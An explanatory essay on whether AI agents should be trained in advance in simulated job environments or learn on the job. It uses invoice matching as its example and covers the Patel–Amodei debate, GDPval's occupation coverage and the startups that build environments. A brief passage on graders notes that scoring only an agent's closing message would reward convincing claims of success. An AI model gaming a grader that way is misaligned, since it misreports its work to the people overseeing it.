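# Training AI on simulated jobs in advance, or letting it learn on the job

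## What a training environment is, and what learning on the job means

An AI model can become good at an office job in two ways. Its developer can make it practise the job before release, in a simulated copy of the software and files the job involves. Or the model can start work at one company and learn there from its own successes and mistakes. AI laboratories have invested heavily in practice before release since 2025, and people in the field disagree about whether it can replace learning on the job.

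Matching invoices is a convenient job for comparing the two. O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US government's database of jobs, puts employment at about 1.6 million in 2024 and lists matching order forms with invoices among the clerks' duties. In what accountants call three-way matching, the clerk compares a supplier's bill with the purchase order, which records what the company asked for, and with the goods receipt, which records what arrived. The clerk posts the invoice to the ledger if all three agree line by line, and reports a discrepancy if, say, the supplier billed for forty chairs and thirty-six arrived.

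*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the job into a small test for AI agents, which are models that can use software tools as well as answer questions. The agent gets six supplier invoices. It must post the ones that match fully, list every discrepancy in the others and submit a report. A program then inspects the simulated ledger, and the agent passes only if it posted exactly the right invoices and listed exactly the right discrepancies.

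A developer could train a model on the same kind of task. The main extra requirement is a way to reset the ledger after each attempt, which ordinary business software can provide. *Anchor* (2026), for example, describes 300 tasks in order fulfilment, stock and manufacturing that run in Odoo, an open-source program companies use to manage orders, stock and invoices. Each task has its own container (a sealed package of software that starts in the same state every time) with a fresh database of customers, vendors and stock. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a fictional company inside Odoo, chosen partly because many copies of the program can run side by side. With a set-up like this, a model can match the same six invoices thousands of times before it reaches any customer.

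A human clerk, by contrast, learns from experience on the job and informal teaching by experienced colleagues. People in jobs at this level usually need one or two years of such training, according to O*NET OnLine. Some of what they learn applies at only one company. *TRACE* (2026) describes such a case, in which an accounts-payable agent handles a $45,000 invoice from an approved, low-risk consultancy. The purchase order shows the same amount, and the agent's written procedure requires no special review below $50,000, so the agent sees no problem. But since October 2024, company policy has sent every invoice over $25,000 to the procurement department, and nobody has updated the procedure. The vendor's record contains a flag for procurement review, which the agent ignores because the procedure does not tell it to look there.

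A clerk who made this mistake would hear about it from procurement and probably not repeat it. A simulated company can also contain an outdated procedure, and a model can practise checking for one. But the simulation's builder can't know the particular number that a future employer will choose.

### What training changes

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training changes these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI, describes training in stages. In *pretraining*, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model and adjust the weights as they go, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but has not been trained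 for a particular job.

Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples prepared in advance. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, and the training process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

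A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so the model that handles a company's ten-thousandth invoice has the same weights as the one that handled the first. Developers do update their systems, by fine-tuning them further or connecting them to databases of recent facts, but the model does not change just from doing work.

### Environments, tasks, graders and rollouts

Training a model on office work with reinforcement learning requires a place where it can attempt the work. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group. They give the usual definitions. An *environment* consists of the actions the model can take, such as clicking, running code or searching documents, and the files, settings and simulated application state that determine what those actions do. A *task* is one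 assignment in that environment. It has a prompt, which states the goal, and a *grader*, which scores the attempt.

In the invoice example, the environment is the simulated accounting program with its orders, receipts and bills. The prompt is the instruction to match the six invoices, and the grader is the program that inspects the ledger at the end. The same environment could hold other tasks, such as finding a duplicate payment. According to Barber and Denain, a copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one, because another code repository is easy to set up. People in the trade use the term loosely, and some call a single container with one task an environment.

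A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the model's last action, and the *pass rate* is the share of rollouts that succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, calls an attempt a "trial" and separates the record of what the agent did and wrote from the outcome, which is the state of the environment afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The distinction matters even more in training than in testing, because a grader that scored only the agent's closing message would reward convincing messages.

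Some results are harder to check than a ledger. Anthropic lists three kinds of grader: code, another AI model that applies a written rubric, and a human expert. Training relies mostly on code and models, because few experts would review thousands of rollouts.

The model works inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory files, passes its actions to the accounting program and returns the results. People generally use "agent" to mean a model and its harness working together.

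### One training step

Suppose the training software starts 64 identical copies of the invoice environment and runs the same model in each. Models choose their outputs partly at random, so the rollouts diverge. In one copy, the model reads every goods receipt and posts the four invoices that match. In another, it skips a receipt and posts a fifth invoice as well. In a third, the ledger returns an ambiguous "submitted" message after the model posts an invoice, and the model posts it again without checking whether the first attempt went through.

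The grader now reads the 64 ledgers and reports. If ten are right, those rollouts score 1 and the other 54 score 0, a pass rate of about 16%.

The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly, making the choices in successful rollouts more probable and those in failed ones less so. Algorithms such as the commonly used GRPO do this by comparing attempts at the same task. Barber and Denain point out that this leaves nothing to learn from when every attempt gets the same score, whether they all pass or all fail.

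The software can now delete the 64 copies, leaving only a small change in the model's weights. The next step uses other tasks. Developers hope that over many such steps the model will learn habits that are useful anywhere, like checking the ledger before posting a second time, and not just memorise the prices of one invented supplier. Improvement on work that the training did not contain is called *transfer*.

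All of this requires work that is *replayable*, meaning that software can return it to the same starting point and run it many times in parallel. For example, software can reset a copy of a ledger, but it can't return a real supplier to the point before the company paid the same bill twice.

### Three forms of learning on the job

If the model is working at the company with the $25,000 rule and someone from procurement complains about the $45,000 invoice, the correction can take effect in three places.

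The simplest place to keep the lesson is the current session. An employee types in the rule, and the model applies it to the next invoice because the rule is now part of the text it is working from. This is called *in-context learning*. It works immediately and doesn't change the model's weights, but the rule is lost when the session closes. It counts as learning on the job in the full sense, a lasting improvement that comes from the agent's own work, only if something carries the lesson into later sessions.

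The harness can carry what the model learns from one day to the next. It can save a note that invoices over $25,000 go to procurement and that the written procedure is out of date, then give the model that note the next morning. It can also save a *skill*, a reusable procedure such as a script that fetches the order, the receipt and the invoice and compares them. Products such as Claude Cowork and Codex already have memory and skill systems of this kind, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 five-stage professional assignments on which the best agent cleared fewer than half the stages. The products' makers fix the overall workflow, and the agent has some choice about what to keep.

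The third place is the model's weights. A developer, or the company if it has the means, can train the model further on records of the agent's work, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The model may then send large invoices to procurement without any reminder. But when a network learns new things in sequence, each change to its shared weights can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers described this problem, usually called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

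*Continual Learning Exam* offers a compact notation that covers these cases:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and *s* for the state that the harness stores outside them, including memories and skills. The experience *e* is whatever there is to learn from, such as the agent's actions, their results and any feedback or scores. *U* is the procedure that uses the experience to turn the old weights and stored state into new ones. The subscript *n* counts these updates, and a single update may draw on many invoices.

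| Where the lesson goes | Weights (θ) | Stored state (*s*) | What becomes of the $25,000 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current session only | Same as before | Same as before | The model applies it until the session ends |
| Notes and skills | Same as before | Changed | The harness supplies it in later sessions |
| The weights | Changed | May change as well | The model can apply it without a note |

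Practice before release also changes θ in response to experience, so the equation alone does not distinguish it from the last row of the table. The two differ in *e*, which in a simulation is a large batch of scored attempts at the same six invoices. At the company, each invoice arrives only once, and feedback may come three weeks later as a complaint, or not come at all.

The same distinction applies when a developer updates a model that is already deployed. If the developer trains the next version on records of invoices that its deployed agents handled, that is learning on the job, even if the update comes months later. If it builds fifty new fictional companies and trains the next version on those, that is practice in advance, even though the earlier version is already at work.

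### From mathematics and code to office work

Before simulated offices existed, developers used reinforcement learning to fit language models to human preferences, though people in the industry tend to treat that as a separate category. The current wave of reinforcement learning began in September 2024 with o1, a model that OpenAI trained to work through problems in long chains of reasoning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, on a single try, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computation for the reinforcement learning.

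Mathematics and programming were natural places to start because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run tests on the code. Mathematics often needs only a problem and an answer, with no environment. By the end of 2025, nearly every other major laboratory had followed OpenAI with reasoning models (Willison, 2025). In a separate post, Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training.

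The tasks then grew closer to real jobs. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments had moved beyond fixing a bug until the tests pass, and were starting to include the code host, issue tracker and editor that programmers use. Office work was becoming a major area of growth, with tasks such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables and updating customer records, often in copies of products like Slack or SAP. Another founder expected such work to "explode" in 2026 because laboratories look for tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies building environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel.

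Moving from mathematics to office work raises a new difficulty, because the right way to handle a $45,000 invoice depends on who is paying it, whereas a correct proof is correct everywhere. Much of real work is a *long tail* of many kinds of task that are each rare but together take up a large part of the working day. Laboratories can keep adding environments, and models may apply what they practise there to jobs that nobody simulated. It is unclear whether this can cover the long tail well enough that a few notes from the employer supply the rest, or whether it only postpones the need for models that keep learning after deployment.

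## The dispute over rehearsing jobs in advance

In an essay of 2 December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that two popular opinions do not fit together. One is that human-level AI is only a few years away, and the other is that laboratories are right to spend so much on training environments. By human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), he meant something like AI that could fully automate 95% of jobs in knowledge work. His argument has three premises:

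1. Either models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, or they will not.
2. If they will, building job skills into them beforehand is pointless.
3. If they will not, AGI is not near.

So anyone who expects AGI soon should think that laboratories are wasting their money on building copies of Slack and Excel to train AI.

Patel supported this by noting that people do not rehearse every piece of software they might one day need. He also argued that robot hardware must already be good enough for useful work, because a person can learn to steer today's robots by remote control with very little training. Yet developers still have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. He concluded that the missing piece was the ability to learn. He expected AGI in a decade or two, and thought that human-level learning on the job might take another five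 to ten years.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

### How much learning counts

The first premise is that models either will or won't learn on the job, but such learning comes in degrees, and the other two premises need different degrees of it. If it means learning what a good employee does over six months, a model that could do that might have little use for rehearsal, but it isn't obvious that a model that couldn't is far from automating most office work. If it only means keeping notes on a company's rules, practice in advance is still useful, because the model has to know how to read a ledger before it starts.

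Much of the progress so far lies between these two. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on memory in AI agents, predicts that better notes and better retrieval from long sessions will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, without a breakthrough. It also describes Kimi K2.5, a model that treats any note it finds at the start of a session as important, even when the note is irrelevant to the work. Patel also expected gradual progress. He predicted that in 2026 laboratories would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be a real but partial advance.

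Patel doubts that notes can pass on skills, though. In June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he compared note-taking agents to a saxophone class in which each student tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another beginner. The objection is fair for skills that take practice, but weaker for facts such as the $25,000 rule, which fits in one sentence. The note readers in his comparison are also beginners, whereas a model that has matched invoices thousands of times in simulation is more like an experienced player who gets a note about the acoustics of a new hall. Notes are probably more useful to a model that has rehearsed, which is a reason to use both rehearsal and notes.

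### Reasons to rehearse even if models can learn

An employer is unlikely to trust a model with its ledger before the model knows how to use one. A model therefore needs some skill before it can learn on the job, and simulated practice can provide it.

Patel adopted a version of this idea six months after writing that the approach was doomed if a human-like learner was close. He imagines an AI in late 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up. The developer then trains what the AI learned into the weights of the shared model. Patel credits practice in training environments with producing an agent that can orient itself in an unfamiliar problem and try something else when it gets stuck. He thinks the trouble with today's models is that they are like a brilliant graduate student who gets one classroom case study after another but never an internship.

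If rehearsal is a bridge of this kind, the second premise is false as Patel first wrote it. But a bridge justifies only limited rehearsal. A new bookkeeper should know what a purchase order is but doesn't need to have used every accounting program. Patel also expects rehearsal to become less important, with most improvement eventually coming from deployment.

Another defence is that it costs less to teach a skill once, before release, than to have the model learn it again for every customer. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but replied that people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. He described a dinner with a biologist who had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook image-classification problem and said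 it would be easy to train a model for it. But the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and the laboratory's next small task would need another training pipeline. Patel thinks human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small task they learn.

The story is persuasive about local skills but doesn't address shared ones. The cost argument has a different weakness, because copies of a model can also share what they learn on the job. If one copy learned Excel at one company and the developer could move that skill into the common weights, the others would not have to learn it again. Rehearsal would still let a model make many mistakes without real consequences, such as a supplier being paid twice.

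### A new round of expert systems

Patel took part of his case from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued that much of the improvement that forecasters credit to better algorithms comes from better data. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge thinks this is almost entirely because Qwen3's developers gave it more data and chose that data to improve the abilities people measure. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle. The drilled child will do much better on the exam even if the two are equally gifted.

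Rehearsing jobs in advance takes a lot of skilled labour. In August 2025 Millidge put the revenues of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each, with most of it coming from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. Doctors and people with PhDs write questions and worked answers. Laboratories also use close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, and many recordings of people doing common tasks on them.

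This reminded Millidge of expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s whose builders wrote down a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, such as which symptoms point to which infection. The programs could be impressive on cases their rules covered but failed easily on others. Today's experts supply examples of their reasoning instead of rules, and models are trained on these examples. Millidge concluded that models which need so much of this training still lack the "critical core of learning" that an AGI must have. He thought that covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

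The comparison describes the labour more accurately than the mechanism. A rule in an expert system did only what its author wrote. Training adjusts weights that the model uses for everything, so practice on one company's invoices can improve its work on another's. In reinforcement learning, the model also finds its own method. How much this matters depends on how far the improvement spreads, and Millidge had no data on that. He described his essay as "theoretically just vibes" and said it had made his expected date for AGI only slightly later. He proposed testing his main claim directly by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, with the same amount of computation, to see where the gains come from.

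Mercor (2025), which provides human experts for AI training, expects people to keep creating evaluations and training agents for as long as the economy contains tasks that humans can do and agents cannot. Mercor profits from that work, so it has an interest in this forecast. Millidge thinks an AI that could really learn on the job would make such laborious, open-ended work unnecessary.

### A production line for skills

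A reader answered Millidge on the forum LessWrong with the opposite hypothesis, in six parts. In the first three, AI companies find a valuable skill that their models lack, build environments and data to teach it, and include those in the next large training run. The reader granted that models learn much less efficiently than human brains, but suggested that by repeating this process the companies might still automate most jobs within a decade or so, and then automate new jobs as they appeared.

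The reader also argued that progress might speed up, because models already transfer some of what they learn to tasks outside their training. The reader's example was Claude, which was getting better at the video game Pokémon even though, the reader believed, Anthropic had not trained it on the game. If transfer grows with model size and training variety, each new task would need less additional training than the one before, until the model could learn a task from a few examples, as people do. The reader called this a possible "escape velocity".

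Models are also automating the production line by writing more of its code. The company as a whole might then acquire skills faster than a person does, even though each model needs far more data. The reader noted that AI took about two years to cover a range of mathematical ability that takes human students several times as long. If all this failed to produce AGI, faster AI research should still bring the missing methods within a few years instead of decades.

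This is a strong reply to the claim that covering jobs one by one must be too slow, but it is weaker for rare and local work. A company that chooses skills by their economic value will train the model on invoice matching early and on one customer's outdated approval procedure last, if ever. A lesson also reaches customers only with the next training run. For such work, the reply therefore depends almost entirely on transfer growing, and Pokémon is thin evidence that it will. Another reader objected that a project is more than a bundle of tasks, so a model might master most office tasks and still be unable to manage the work. The writer of the six parts gave this hypothesis substantial weight but did not claim to know which one was right.

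### The laboratories' bet on variety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea that environments are meant to cover jobs. In a February 2026 interview, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him why companies teach models to use Slack if an agent that can learn anything on the fly will soon arrive. Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic, which aimed to collect varied data so that the model would generalise, not to teach it every skill.

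Amodei compares this to the history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, on a narrow range of literary text, and improvement on that text did not carry over well to other kinds. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected text from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and the model trained on this broader range of text began to generalise. Amodei remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern by doing a rough linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do. He thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He also told Patel that Anthropic sees performance rise with training time across a wide variety of tasks, in the same regular way as in pretraining.

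Amodei conceded that it is a puzzle why models train on trillions of words when people get by on far fewer. He suggested that training a model falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a newborn brain already has a great deal of structure, while a new network starts with random weights. If so, the fair comparison for an employee's first months at work is with what the finished model can pick up within a session, not with its training run. Amodei described this in-context learning as like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and more short-term. A session of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) holds as much text as a person could read in days or weeks.

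He thought broad training and in-context learning together might be enough for what he called a "country of geniuses in a data center". He was not sure, but he expected them to get most of the way there and to generate trillions of dollars in revenue. This view contradicts the third premise. He added that Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, with a good chance of success within a year or two.

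Patel based his objection on his own work. He had tried for years to build tools that would, for instance, pick the best clips from a transcript. The models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he couldn't help them improve as he would an employee. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei replied that an AI with good control of a computer could study the earlier episodes, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and ask questions. He guessed that this would be possible in one to three years. He also said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can read the code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written record of the work, and few other jobs have one. Both may be right, since an accounts department has records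 too, but those for the $45,000 invoice included an out-of-date procedure.

In his June essay, Patel stated the laboratories' position more fully than Amodei had. The argument is that models that practise millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments will acquire general habits of problem-solving, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. It would not matter that a model in training learns perhaps a millionth as efficiently as a person, because the developer trains it once and then uses it in billions of sessions. And if six months of experience at a company could fit into one session, the weights would never need to change.

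Patel called it an open empirical question whether practice generalises this well, even if spending on environments rose from billions of dollars to a trillion. One of his main reasons for doubt was Amodei's remark that a model may get worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel took this as a hint that skill on short tasks doesn't automatically become skill on long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it. His other main reason was that much valuable work, such as building a business or winning an election, can't be replayed.

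Another difficulty with the comparison to GPT-2 is that OpenAI only had to collect text that was already on the web. No comparable store of resettable jobs with graders exists, so laboratories have to build a variety of them one by one, and the history of pretraining doesn't show how many are enough. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think no number would be enough. They are founders of Oak Lab, which aims to build continually learning agents, so they also have a commercial interest. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. The hypothesis implies that agents need to do some learning after release, but it leaves open whether a page of notes would be enough.

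### Leaving the problem to automated researchers

Even if rehearsing office work never produces a model that learns as people do, laboratories might still get one by training models to do AI research and letting them find the missing method. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible", because humans had been trying to find it for most of a century and the automated researcher would have to succeed without a child's basic learning abilities.

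He also thought that a laboratory that trains its models to use PowerPoint as a consultant would must expect them to keep generalising and learning poorly, since an AI researcher doesn't need that skill. This inference is shaky. A laboratory may teach PowerPoint because consultants will pay for it next year, or because it wants variety for the reason Amodei gave.

In a comment on Patel's essay, one reader pointed out that models don't have to learn like children to speed up ordinary research. Suppose learning on the job is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace. If models take over nearly all the coding within a few years and become good at analysing experiments, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might shrink to between one and three.

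Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) develops this reply in the most detail. It distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but Google DeepMind's AlphaZero could master either game with the same learning algorithm. Similarly, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works well for images, sound and robot control. So if automated researchers found an algorithm that learns from little data, it would probably work in real offices even if they had developed it entirely on simulated tasks. They could check this by testing it on kinds of software they had not used during development.

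Data about real jobs would then be fairly easy to gather. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their screens for four months, that would give about 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of such a research boom. But it concedes that skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer fairly little to other tasks. If that continues, laboratories may have to build training environments for most parts of AI research before they can automate that research.

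This reply makes early AGI more plausible and gives laboratories a reason to rehearse AI research, but it does little to justify training AI on simulated office work. If a far better learner is coming soon, laboratories could leave tasks such as invoice matching until it arrives, unless they want the revenue in the meantime.

Patel has since changed his mind about automated research because of a series of debates and AI's progress in fields where a program can check the answer. Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He now expects AI to at least equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. He also argued that AI is already speeding up its own development, citing an assessment that METR,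 an independent evaluation organisation, made after three months inside Anthropic.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that present models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities, and said it was naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and suppose that it could do all white-collar work. But he no longer expects these missing abilities to delay AGI for a decade.

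The language-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering and will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, automated research might give laboratories cheaper and better environments but not a new kind of learner. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a similar disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave many years in which a model that had rehearsed bookkeeping could be useful.

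### Facts that would decide it

The reader who wrote the six-part reply wished that someone would put numbers on the disagreement, and asked in particular what it would cost to give every major job the treatment that mathematics and coding have had. A simple calculation shows which numbers matter. Suppose that work contains *N* kinds of task, that practice in one environment makes a model competent at *k* of them, and that a share *r* of tasks changes each year enough to need new practice. If an environment costs *c* and no two environments overlap, then

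$$\text{initial cost} = \frac{cN}{k}, \qquad \text{yearly cost} = \frac{rcN}{k}$$

If there were 100,000 kinds of task and a tenth of them changed each year, laboratories would need 100,000 environments at the start and 10,000 more each year without transfer (*k* = 1). With *k* = 100, they would need 1,000 at the start and 100 more each year. These figures are invented, and real skills overlap less neatly, but the example shows how much the number of environments depends on transfer. Millidge, who compares the approach to expert systems, in effect suspects that *k* is small. Amodei is betting that it is large. According to the six-part reply, *k* will also grow while automation pushes *c* down.

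A useful test would measure whether models that have practised in more environments learn an unfamiliar task faster after release, with no further training. If they do, rehearsal is helping to produce the general learner that Patel said it could not replace. If they improve only at tasks close to the ones they practised, the cost of rehearsal grows with the length of the tail and never ends, because *r* is not zero.

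Simulating jobs might be worthwhile even if it were very expensive, provided nothing else worked, so the comparison also depends on how good learning on the job becomes. If an agent could reliably learn a company's approval rules in its first week, there would be little reason to simulate them. *Continual Learning Exam* shows that current agents fall well short of that. Until they improve, a laboratory that wants to sell a bookkeeping agent has to teach it most of the skill beforehand.

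## Choosing which jobs to simulate and who builds the simulations

Laboratories can't simulate every job at once, and they say little in public about how they choose. Judging by their suppliers' accounts, they seem to consider four things: how much the work is worth, how easily a program can grade it, whether current models fail at it, and whether people who know the job will help build the simulation. Invoice matching is a good candidate on all four counts. More than a million Americans work as bookkeeping clerks, a program can check the ledger, agents still make mistakes, and experienced bookkeepers are easy to find.

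Programming is valuable as well as easy to grade. In *General Catalyst Backs Coding Data Startup Proximal As It Reaches Revenue Milestone* (The Information), Palazzolo notes that AI developers want data "especially in lucrative areas like software engineering". Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that coding environments were still the most sought after in January 2026. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) Developers may also choose a less valuable job because it is easier to grade. A manager's decision to reorganise a department may be worth more than matching a thousand invoices, but no program can check the same afternoon whether the decision was right.

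A job is also a poor target if the model already does it well, or can't do it at all, because training needs some rollouts to succeed and others to fail. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Halluminate, a nine-person startup that works only on finance, tests leading models on financial tasks and builds environments aimed at the failures it finds (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). This method works only where somebody has written a test, so it can't find failures in a probate clerk's work, for example, if nobody has tried models on it.

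Building the simulations requires experts because software engineers can copy an accounting program but may not know how a bookkeeper uses it. According to Kourabi and Patel, contractors from the profession design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward, usually on contracts of at least three months. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them, and a researcher worried about contractors who use a language model to do their writing.

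### GDPval's list of occupations

A laboratory can also start from official statistics and work down to individual tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for a benchmark released in September 2025. The benchmark is for testing models, not training them, so its list of jobs may not match the ones OpenAI simulates. But the paper is the most detailed public account of how a laboratory ranks jobs.

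OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. It assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers, then estimated the occupation's total wages by multiplying employment by average pay. The wage data covered 831 occupations, or 761 without catch-all categories such as "Surgeons, All Other".

The next step removed jobs that people do mostly away from a computer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each of an occupation's tasks in the O*NET database as digital or not. OpenAI then calculated a digital share:

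$$D = \sum_i w_i d_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if task $i$ is digital and 0 if it isn't. The weight $w_i$ reflects how relevant, important and frequent the task is, according to O*NET's surveys. An occupation qualified if $D$ was at least 0.6, and OpenAI took the five qualifying occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. The final list has 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

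People from those occupations then wrote tasks based on their own work. OpenAI required at least four years of experience (the average was 14) and accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo. At least three people reviewed every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

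How much of the economy's work this covers depends on what one counts. O*NET has 1,016 occupations, of which 923 have task data, with 18,796 tasks in total, according to *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with O*NET and found that GDPval had the broadest coverage. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that the data company Snorkel AI wrote for 36 occupations missing from GDPval, such as purchasing managers and environmental scientists.

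| What one counts | Covered | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in GDPval | 44 | 923 | 4.8% |
| Occupations in GDPval and GDPWorks | 80 | 923 | 8.7% |
| O*NET tasks in GDPval's public set, by OpenAI's count | 208 | 1,470 | 14% |
| The same tasks against all of O*NET | 208 | 18,796 | 1.1% |
| Broad job families in GDPval | 11 | 23 | 48% |

OpenAI's total of 1,470 tasks presumably covers only the 44 chosen occupations. The last row is an interpretation of Wang and colleagues' figure of 47.8%, which matches 11 of O*NET's 23 job families. The occupation shares are also approximate, because OpenAI merged some of O*NET's finer categories. The 48% is more informative if practice on an accountant's tasks also improves a model's work as a budget analyst, but the 1.1% is closer to the truth if skills hardly transfer.

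The choice of tasks narrows the coverage further. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people, and they put the full context of each task into the prompt. When they shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. An accounts clerk whose written procedure omits the $25,000 rule has the same difficulty, and self-contained tasks leave out this work of figuring out the context.

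### Startups, expert firms and laboratories

By January 2026, more than 35 companies had started up to sell environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. Almost all were very young, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Some hired overseas developers to copy the pages of sites such as DoorDash. OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, its agent for using the web. Other startups copied workplace software such as Slack and Salesforce. Builders can combine these copies so that, for example, a simulated colleague sends a change of plan while the model is writing code.

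Newer startups try to simulate more of the workplace. Bespoke Labs builds imitation firms with large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Its investors include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. The jobs it copies include customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

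The laboratories strongly influence what these startups build. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, told Shao that four of the five leading US laboratories with closed models were paying customers, though this is the company's own claim. Wu also said that selling to ordinary businesses or moving into other industries was not a current priority. A hospital that wants an agent for its billing office therefore has little direct say in what a firm like Halluminate simulates.

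Larger companies that hire experts for AI training, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, used to sell mainly labelled data and now sell environments as well. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a new project faster than a laboratory could hire. Scale AI, once one of the biggest, lost much of this business after Meta absorbed most of the company, because other laboratories didn't want Meta to see what data they requested. Scale AI still does some of this work, and wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments.

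In July 2026 Mercor bought one of its own suppliers, Deeptune. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reports that Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years. Mercor has a network of more than five million experts who write tasks and ways to check them, so the combined company can supply both the software and the work done in it. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that models could now learn almost any task that people can clearly define and score, but that there were too few environments to train them in. He has an obvious interest in that view, and much work can't be defined and scored that clearly. But the purchase suggests that he believes it, since he told Fortune that he had invested in Deeptune four months earlier mainly because he intended to buy it.

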